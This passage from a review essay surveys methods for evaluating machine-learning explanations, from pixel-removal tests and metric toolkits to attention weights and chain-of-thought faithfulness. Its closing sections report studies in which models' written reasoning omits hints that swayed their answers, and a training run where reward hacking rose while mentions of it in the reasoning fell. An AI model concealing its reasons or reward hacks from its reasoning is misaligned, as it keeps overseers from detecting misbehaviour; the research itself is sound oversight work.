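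To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained networks on only the pattern of removed pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, these networks reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network that saw the full images. The leak may also help explain why methods did worse than chance in 2018, since a random pattern of gaps contains no information about the class.

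Their solution, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the gaps hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Neighbours directly beside, above or below the pixel get twice the weight of diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues checked the result by removing pixels in two orders. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when its highest-ranked pixels are removed first and slowly when its lowest-ranked pixels are removed first. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the two orders produced unrelated rankings of eight methods, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also made little difference to the new rankings, so ROAD leaves it out, which cut the time to score one method from 3,903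 seconds to 33.

### A preference for blurred maps

Even when the gaps are hidden, their shape affects how much information is lost. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed this with two rankings that ignore the network. They removed half of the pixels from a dataset of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but 28 per cent when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. A network can infer a scattered pixel from its neighbours, whereas a rectangle may remove the bird's whole head.

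They then blurred ordinary saliency maps before running the tests. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more informative about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across unaltered maps, smoothness accounted for 82 to 95 per cent of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the fraction removed.

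They also constructed a case in which a worthless map gets a perfect ROAR score. Each image has two pixels, the first of which determines the label while the second is noise. One map highlights whichever pixel the model relies on. Another always highlights the first pixel, regardless of the model. The second map contains no information about the model, but its score is perfect because removing the pixel it highlights always removes the information about the label.

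*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides an earlier example of the same effect in practice. Its attribution method scored slightly lower on ROAR than two methods with smoother maps, and caught up after its creators smoothed its maps too.

### One round of training for every method

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, looked for a compromise between retraining for every method and not retraining at all. They give the original network extra training on images with random parts missing, so that it adapts to gaps without learning from the shape of a particular map. One round of this training serves every method. To score a map, they delete a random selection of its highest-ranked pixels, never removing a larger share of the image than was missing in training. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of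 Vision Models* (2024) applies the same idea more narrowly, training on images with at most one patch missing and deleting one patch at a time.

To check their test, F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues created explanations whose order of quality they already knew. They added increasing amounts of noise to a map from an established method, making six versions from best to worst. For GradCAM maps on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset similar to CIFAR-10, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the reverse order when the highest-ranked pixels were removed. F-Fidelity got the order mostly right, with a correlation of 0.60, and got it perfectly right on a second image dataset. On a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment, plain deletion also recovered the order perfectly, so unfamiliar inputs may be less of a problem for some text tasks.

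However, added noise is an easy fault to detect, and a test that detects it may still rank two different methods wrongly. F-Fidelity also tests a network that differs from the original, though less than a retrained one does.

### Influence and cost

ROAR spread quickly. Song and colleagues list 11 papers from 2019 to 2025 that used it to compare attribution methods, and note its use on text, graphs and time series as well as images. One benchmark for models trained on hospital records used ROAR as its primary measure.

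The computation ROAR requires restricted its use. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports running ROAR only on CIFAR-10 because every method needs a new network at every step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes ROAR as one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but reports that researchers have applied it at small scale for the same reason.

Computing time cannot be the only reason that ROAR did not replace the older tests. ROAD takes less than 1 per cent of the time ROAR does and has been available in the Quantus library since 2022, yet new papers still rely on plain deletion and insertion. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses both to compare its attribution method with others. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) also uses both, and fills in the missing pixels with the average colour, much as ROAR did, but does not retrain the model. *For Those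 Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and optimises the areas under the two curves directly, though it scores its maps with two different fillings because the results are known to depend on that choice. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) keeps the basic idea of deletion but corrects for the amount of information removed, which can otherwise put some methods at an unfair disadvantage.

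It is less clear that ROAR led researchers to better explanations. Hooker and colleagues called the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad "important progress", and in 2024 Zheng and colleagues still used SmoothGrad-Squared as an example of a good explanation to degrade. But on CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients ranked lower with either technique than without it, both under ROAR and with their own way of filling in removed pixels. The squared version of Guided Backprop did well under ROAD, though. Since both tests favour smooth maps, anyone who adopted these methods because of their scores may have got smoother maps that were no more faithful.

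## Metric toolkits, planted answers and tests that disagree

The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the removed pixels, the size of the patches and the share of the image removed. For years researchers had little standard code for such tests, so two teams could both report a method's "faithfulness" but calculate it differently. Several groups tried to fix this by collecting metrics in shared software.

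### What the toolkits standardise

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, fixed nearly everything that can vary in an evaluation. Their benchmark for tables of data, such as loan applications, supplies seven real datasets and one artificial one, trained models for each, six attribution methods, a random baseline and 11 metrics. Eight metrics measure faithfulness and three measure stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Users can compare scores between groups, such as men and women, to see whether one group gets worse explanations. Public leaderboards rank the methods.

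Hedström and colleagues released Quantus in 2022 and described it in a journal article in 2023. It standardises only the metrics and leaves the choice of data and model to the user. It sorts the metrics into six families, including faithfulness and robustness (another name for stability). Localisation metrics check whether a saliency map falls on a region marked in advance, and complexity metrics check whether it concentrates on a few features. Randomisation metrics include the 2018 weight test. Axiomatic metrics check formal properties, such as whether the scores add up to the model's output.

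Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) counted 27 metrics in Quantus and compiled a much larger catalogue of their own in *Unifying VXAI*. They examined 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one. They merged the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups and standardised their names and categories, but ran no tests. They found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, and that there is no single accepted way to measure faithfulness, although 18 of the 41 groups target it directly.

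### How often explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that the main explanation methods often give different answers. This makes having more metrics matter more. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. They didn't care about differences in the raw scores, which different methods calculate on different scales. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

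The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. They then compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One of them, SHAP, takes the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the features could be introduced.

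On COMPAS, a dataset with only seven features for each criminal defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. On news articles, where every word is a feature, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of about 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

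Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the pairs that included it. They chose Gradient × Input, which multiplies the gradient by the value of each feature, in only 7.0 per cent. A third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were based on intuition about the case, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a metric. The samples are small but include people whose job is to explain models to customers and managers.

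### Scoring methods against known weights

OpenXAI appeared four months later from an overlapping team. It uses the same six measures to compare an explanation with a correct answer rather than with another explanation. For some of its tests, the correct answer comes from a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone can read the weights, so they can serve as the correct answer even on real data. The table gives some results for a logistic regression. The first three columns of scores are for a dataset of credit applications, and the last is for the artificial dataset. Instability is on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better.

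| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Change in output when top features are perturbed | Instability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 11.58 |
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 2.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 9.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.17 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.076 | 9.10 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.50 |
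| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 9.35 |

SHAP, the practitioners' favourite, did hardly better than random scores, and on rank agreement it did worse. The gradient of a logistic regression is its list of weights, all multiplied by the same number, so the perfect scores come from comparing the weights with themselves. SHAP can describe the model correctly and still score badly, because it measures how much each input contributes to the gap between one prediction and the average. Suppose a loan model gives debt twice the weight of income, with both measured relative to the average applicant, and one applicant has average debt and a very low income. The gradient ranks debt first, because a change in debt would move her score most. SHAP gives debt zero, because her debt is average, and attributes the whole gap between her score and the average one to her income.

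The column for perturbed features depends on the same choice, so it isn't independent support for the gradient. OpenXAI perturbs features by adding random noise, and Picard and colleagues proved that in a linear model this favours rankings by weight alone.

Even the names of the methods are less standard than they look, as two studies seem to have tested different versions of Integrated Gradients under the same name. On a logistic regression, the method's final multiplication would make its ranking resemble that of Gradient × Input, so its perfect score in OpenXAI implies that the software left this step out. In the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, Integrated Gradients consistently agreed with Gradient × Input and disagreed with the plain gradient, which implies that the step was included.

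### Planting an answer in the data

A neural network has no short list of weights to check an explanation against, so researchers plant the answer in the training data. But the network may not learn the planted answer. Agarwal and colleagues describe data in which the correct label depends only on features A and B, but an accurate network can rely on C and D instead because they are closely correlated with A and B. An explanation that correctly named C and D would then score badly.

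Their generator, SynthGauss, avoids the problem by creating well-separated clusters of data points and making all the features independent within each cluster. For each cluster, it randomly draws a list of which features matter and a weight for each, then computes the labels from these. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on such data must follow the planted answer. But making the features independent also makes the data somewhat less realistic. In a bank's records, income, debt and postcode are all correlated, and such correlations are part of the reason people need an explanation to find out which one the model uses.

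*FunnyBirds*, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), uses computer-generated pictures of cartoon birds in 50 classes, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To measure how much a network relies on the beak, the researchers redraw the bird without it and record how much the network's score changes. A good explanation should give the beak a matching importance. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak resembles pictures the network was trained on, unlike a photograph full of grey squares. The researchers tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Like any deletion test, this one can underrate a part that gives the network the same information as another part.

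In *XAI-TRIS* (2023), Clark, Wilming and Haufe hid small Tetris-like shapes in noisy images. The pixels of those shapes are the planted answer. In the easiest version, one class contains a T-shaped piece in one place and the other contains an L-shaped piece elsewhere. In the hardest version, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two match, so neither shape alone indicates the class. Popular attribution methods often did no better than random maps or an edge detector, and different network designs produced very different maps for the same problem.

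Some of these failures depend on what counts as an error. In one version of the images, neighbouring pixels share noise, so a network can use the background to cancel the noise that covers a shape. XAI-TRIS counts a map that highlights the background as wrong because the background alone contains no information about the class, even though the network uses it. Hooker and colleagues' artificial test of ROAR, with its 12 "useless" features, had the same ambiguity.

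Planted answers remain the most popular approach. In the catalogue by Dembinsky and colleagues, 119 papers proposed a test of this kind, counting those that use images and texts in which people marked the correct answer by hand. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) has since added another. Such tests can expose mistakes that other metrics miss. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Guidotti in which methods that imitate a model with a simpler one did not recover all the features that mattered, so close imitation can be an unreliable sign of a good explanation. Failure on a simple planted task is therefore informative, at least if the network learned the task, but success is harder to generalise from because real data have correlated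 features and many overlapping clues, and the network may not use the ones a designer would expect.

### A limit on what attribution can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that better engineering cannot fix some failures of methods that are both complete and linear, two properties many researchers consider desirable. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its output for a baseline, such as an average applicant. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP and the usual form of Integrated Gradients have both properties.

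Suppose, for example, that a bank predicts risk from income alone, and gives 20 points to the average applicant and 50 to one particular applicant. Completeness requires the score for income to be 30, the difference between the two. The applicant asks whether earning slightly more would lower her risk. In model A it would, but in model B it would raise her risk, because the risk curve has a small bump at her income. Both models give the two applicants 20 and 50 points, so income gets a score of 30 in both, and anyone who sees only the explanation must give her the same answer for both.

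If this person says "yes" with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B. The first figure is the sensitivity, or the rate of correct answers when the truth is yes. The second is the specificity, the rate when the truth is no. They add up to 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. Linearity lets the argument extend to many inputs, and the theorem states that for questions of this kind and a sufficiently flexible class of models,

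sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

The questions include whether an applicant could get a better result by changing a feature, and whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore. Answering them is among the main reasons people want explanations. But the theorem is about the worst case. It shows that some models will defeat the method, not that the models people train usually do. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which lacks completeness and measures the slope the applicant asked about. Once someone has stated the question this precisely, they may not need an attribution method, because, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out, they can run the model on changed inputs and look at the results.

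### Testing the metrics

The same doubts apply to the metrics. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, and explained its predictions with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradCAM. One faithfulness metric ranked the gradient first of the three, and another ranked it last. One of these metrics was a version of deletion, and the other blanks out random sets of pixels and checks whether the network's score falls most for the sets with the highest total attribution.

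Their tool, MetaQuantus, scores the reliability of the metrics themselves, using the same checks for trivial and drastic changes that the revised randomisation tests later went through. A change to the image or the network's weights counts as trivial if the prediction stays the same. MetaQuantus can't check validity, meaning whether a metric measures what it is supposed to, because that would require knowing the correct explanations. A low score is a good reason to distrust a metric, but a high score is weaker evidence in its favour, because a reliable metric can still be consistently wrong.

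Unreliable metrics might explain some of the conflicts, but Shanklin and colleagues proved that reversals can occur even when each metric is calculated perfectly. Their proof uses a model with four features, each on or off, which outputs 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, depending on the feature. They score three explanations on three metrics. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict these drops. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on the two features an explanation ranks highest.

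| Scores given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two are kept (lower is better) | Loss when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The model is invented, but the experiment with digits shows that such reversals also happen with real models. Shanklin and colleagues do not estimate how often.

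They then write eight faithfulness metrics in one general form. Each metric specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the output counts as evidence for the explanation, and how to combine the results. The eight differ in these choices because they test different claims about the model. If this is right, it makes little sense to average several metrics into one overall score, as some papers do.

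### The call to define the problem first

In *Explainable AI Needs Formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that popular methods cannot reliably answer questions about models or data because nobody designed them to solve a well-defined problem. They say researchers should first state mathematically what an explanation is for, then derive what would make it correct, and only then design methods and metrics. On this view, most of the metrics in the toolkits measure how well a method performs a task that nobody has defined.

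Their main evidence concerns features like the background pixels in XAI-TRIS. Three of the same researchers helped to create XAI-TRIS or apply it to this problem. Suppose a hospital weighs patients in their wheelchairs and a model estimates each patient's weight from the total and the weight of the chair. The chair's weight is unrelated to the patient's, but the model has to subtract it, so attribution methods mark it as important. A doctor who read the explanation as a list of things related to body weight would be misled.

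One could reply that the explanation was right, because the model does use the weight of the chair and an engineer checking the model would need to know that. This is a good objection to counting such features as errors in every benchmark, but it barely weakens the general argument. Haufe and colleagues expect different uses to need different definitions of correctness, and the doctor and the engineer are an example.

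Shanklin and colleagues agree that researchers should make these choices explicit, but show that a precise definition can still be hard to justify. They examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for choosing which reasons to list in a refusal letter. It uses a relative of SHAP to divide the difference in risk between the refused applicant and an approved one among the possible reasons, then lists the reasons with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points each to the short history and heavy credit use, so a letter with two reasons lists the missed payments and enquiries instead. But correcting either omitted factor would remove 4 points, more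 than correcting either listed one. The applicant would also have no reason to check the record of credit use, even if it were mistaken.

The procedure is fully formal, but whether it is correct depends on whether the letter should apportion responsibility or help the applicant, and the law gives some support to both aims. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting does settle whom to compare the applicant with. Because the letter explains why the bank refused her rather than approving her, it should compare her with someone close to the borderline for approval, not with an ideal customer.

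Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose trusting an explanation when several different methods agree on it, much as scientists trust a result that several kinds of instrument confirm. This doesn't require a single definition of a correct explanation. Because all the methods could agree and still be wrong, they also require each method to give consistent results across related cases. But explanation methods are often closely related. SmoothGrad averages gradients, so its agreement with the gradient in the experiments on COMPAS was hardly independent confirmation. Researchers can also create agreement through training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something to control while training the model. This may make the model easier to explain, but once agreement is a training target,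 it is much weaker evidence that the explanations are true.

### Comparable results or favourable metrics

The toolkits made some results easier to compare. Two researchers who run the same Quantus metric with the same settings on the same model now do the same calculation, which nobody could safely assume before. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) released its newer quality measure as part of Quantus, and *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several types of data, sorts automatic metrics into Quantus's six families. OpenXAI makes results more comparable still because it also fixes the data and the models, and its random baseline makes it obvious when a method has learned next to nothing.

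But the toolkits also made it easy to try many metrics and report only the best. In the OpenXAI results, SmoothGrad agreed perfectly with the model's weights, but its stability was not far from that of random scores. Using only standard, published metrics, a paper promoting SmoothGrad could report the agreement and omit the stability, while one promoting Gradient × Input could report the stability and omit the agreement.

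It is hard to prove that authors do this, because they seldom list the metrics they tried and left out. The indirect evidence is fairly strong for counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would reverse the model's decision. Stefanowski observes that papers introducing new counterfactual methods generally show better results than earlier methods on selected metrics, but that many of these metrics conflict and no method is best overall. Many of the methods directly optimise the metrics their authors then report. Stefanowski compares this to an older debate about whether steady gains by new classification methods had been an "illusion of progress".

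The counts in the catalogue suggest that researchers also like to write their own tests. Dembinsky and colleagues included a paper only if it proposed a metric or a new variant, so the 119 papers on planted or annotated answers did more than reuse a shared benchmark. They advise researchers to report several complementary metrics and to compare every score with a random baseline. Some researchers want journals to require checks across several methods. For now, authors who use Quantus don't have to report the metrics on which a new method did badly.

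## Attention weights and written reasoning as explanations

The toolkits score explanations that a separate method computes from a trained model. Language models also produce two things that look like explanations. Attention weights determine how much the model draws on each word of its input, and the chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out. Because both come from the model itself, many researchers assumed they were faithful.

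### Different weights, same prediction

A typical language model of the late 2010s used a recurrent network to turn each word of a text into a list of numbers that also reflected the words around it. An attention layer then gave each word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the model based its prediction on the weighted average of the lists. A heat map of the weights seems to show which words mattered to the prediction.

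In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used ten datasets, from film reviews to hospital discharge notes, to test whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One of the two had previously presented attention as a source of interpretability. They reasoned that faithful weights should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient or the change in output when the word is left out, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction.

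The agreement was weak. On a scale where 0 means unrelated rankings and 1 means identical ones, attention and the gradient had an average correlation of 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. On most datasets, the other measures agreed with each other considerably better than with attention, though Jain and Wallace did not treat them as correct answers. In a simpler model that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This fits their suggested cause, which is that the numbers at one position in a recurrent network contain information about the rest of the text, so a large weight on a word is not a weight on that word alone.

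For the second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output. Then, for each text, they used a computer search to find weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For one scathing film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the model gave a strongly negative score of 0.01. The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words cannot both be responsible. The search succeeded for a large share of texts. The clearest exception was texts about patients whom the model identified as diabetic. A few words probably determine that diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

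### Four stricter tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied six months later in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing, but not the search for alternative weights. A model computes its attention weights with components that it learned together with everything else. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights from outside, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Their search also had a great deal of freedom, because the average film review in the data has 179 words and the output is a single number. It is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same number.

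Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using six of the datasets. In the first, they forced the model to give every word equal weight. On the diabetes task, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On one of the two news datasets, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both news datasets.

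Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting weights, to see how much attention varies from this alone. For patients without diabetes, it varied so much that the differences found by the 2019 search looked less remarkable.

They also replaced the search with a trained adversary, a complete new model that learns to copy the original's predictions on all the texts while keeping its attention weights as far from the original's as possible. The adversary often succeeded. On film reviews, it matched the original's accuracy with clearly different weights. But its weights could not move as far as the text-by-text search had implied without its predictions diverging from the original's, except on a dataset of single sentences, where attention had hardly mattered.

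The last test used attention weights to guide a simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights contain information about which words matter, the simpler model should do better with them. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
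| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat even those that the simple model learned, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights were much worse. So ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary. However, this test has the same ambiguity as ROAR. It shows that the weights pick out words that are informative about the label, but not that the original model relied on those words.

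The two sides came to agree on most of the facts, but not on what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and said this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for a prediction, so two incompatible answers could not both be right. Wiegreffe and Pinter held that attention offers one of several possible explanations. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a second one doesn't count against the first. But researchers then need people to judge plausibility, and Jain and Wallace had not asked any.

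### The assumptions behind the tests

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg drew on this exchange to separate faithfulness from plausibility. They warned that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it, using attention as their example. They also gave another reason not to judge faithfulness by comparing explanations with reasons that people have marked. Users need explanations of a model's mistakes as much as of its successes, and a person's idea of the right reason doesn't show why a model went wrong.

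Jacovi and Goldberg's survey found three assumptions behind the existing tests, which they describe but do not defend. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The trained adversary depends on this assumption because it is a different model from the one whose attention is being tested. But two loan models may refuse the same people even though one uses postcodes and the other uses telephone area codes, and faithful explanations of the two should then differ. The second assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs that get similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg connect Jain and Wallace's search with this assumption. The third, which underlies heat maps and deletion tests, is that each part of the input contributes independently. It fails for the loan model that refuses anyone with either a bad postcode or a large debt.

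Researchers mostly used these assumptions to construct counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted them to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, which suits the attention results better. The weights made a difference for diabetic patients and almost none for news articles, and a verdict on attention in general hides that variation.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is easier to read and more persuasive than a heat map. The most common test of its faithfulness introduces a known influence on the model's answer. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, then ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Other hints are less obvious,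 such as black squares that mark the correct option in every worked example.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 and found that such cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied it to models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training rewarded using hints, models used them more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in a question and then used one.

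Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, including several of the leading ones in early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with six types of hint, and the hints changed 10,276 of their answers. The models acknowledged the hints at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also differed by type of hint. The models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with people, and 35.5 per cent of the type they acknowledged least.

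These rates depend on who or what judges whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For one type of hint, two of the classifiers agreed hardly more often than chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But a final answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

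### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model uses its written reasoning at all. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with meaningless filler, then had the model answer from the altered version. If the answer never changes, the model did not need the reasoning and may have written it to fit an answer it had already reached. Results for Claude models varied substantially by task.

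The corruption test applies deletion to the model's own writing, and its result can contradict that of the hint test. Suppose the professor favours B, and the model writes three sentences in favour of B without mentioning the professor. This reasoning fails the hint test, but it passes the corruption test if replacing the three sentences with dots changes the answer, because the answer then depended on them.

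Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how often this happens. In three small models, the hint test classified at least 80 per cent of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of that reasoning, and up to 60 per cent, passed a second test that replaces the reasoning with dots. A third test adjusts the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then checks whether its answer changes. For one model, at least half of the reasoning that they could test this way passed. Another model did better on the dots test and worse on the unlearning test.

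### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model performs a vast number of operations in parallel, and a few paragraphs cannot report them all. Reasoning that does not mention the professor may still accurately describe the other considerations that led to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava offer two kinds of evidence. First, they had each model answer the same question many times and calculated the probability that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this probability reached about 0.9 for one model at k = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. They take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting. But this probability cannot fall as k increases. A model that mentions the hint in one attempt out of ten will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 81 per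 cent of the time, and a user normally reads only one attempt. With the black squares and with hints hidden in the question's formatting, more attempts hardly raised the probability for the small models. Zaman and Srivastava see this contrast as evidence that chance alone does not explain the rise, but it would also appear if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

The second kind of evidence is stronger. The researchers took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint, but that did not mention the hint, and attached it to the original question without the hint. If the probability of answer B is 10 per cent with the original reasoning and 40 per cent with the transplanted reasoning, the hint has an indirect effect of 30 percentage points through the text. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of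 questions, so the reasoning carried some of the hint's influence on the answer. In a larger reasoning model, however, the effect was negative for hints in the formatting.

This refutes the claim that such reasoning is always a justification written after the model has settled on an answer. But the reasoning can still omit why the model chose B. If a professor's opinion leads the model to write a one-sided case for B, and that case leads it to answer B, the reader doesn't learn that the professor's opinion was the reason.

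Zaman and Srivastava also report that the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the cases it flagged were real mentions, and it found only 31 per cent of all real mentions. They repeated two of their tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Others suggest that the standard should depend on how the explanation is used. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can help people catch bad behaviour even if it does not exactly match the model's computation. For monitoring, the reasoning has to reveal the dangerous cases, and a test with harmless hints may understate or overstate how often it does. In one experiment Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

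### Training on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning may stop being informative if developers train against it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from a training run that put direct pressure on the reasoning. During this run, the model sometimes used reward hacks, ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted these words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

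In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. Even at the end of that run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks.

Anthropic has repeatedly trained against written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this can mislead evaluators, who may mistake deliberate misbehavior for an accident because the model's reasoning looks innocent. Later models can learn to produce similarly misleading reasoning if developers train them on the affected reasoning. Training could also make the hint test less reliable. Zaman and Srivastava fear that developers will train models to mention planted hints,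 which would raise their scores without making the rest of their reasoning more accurate.

### Research after the disputes

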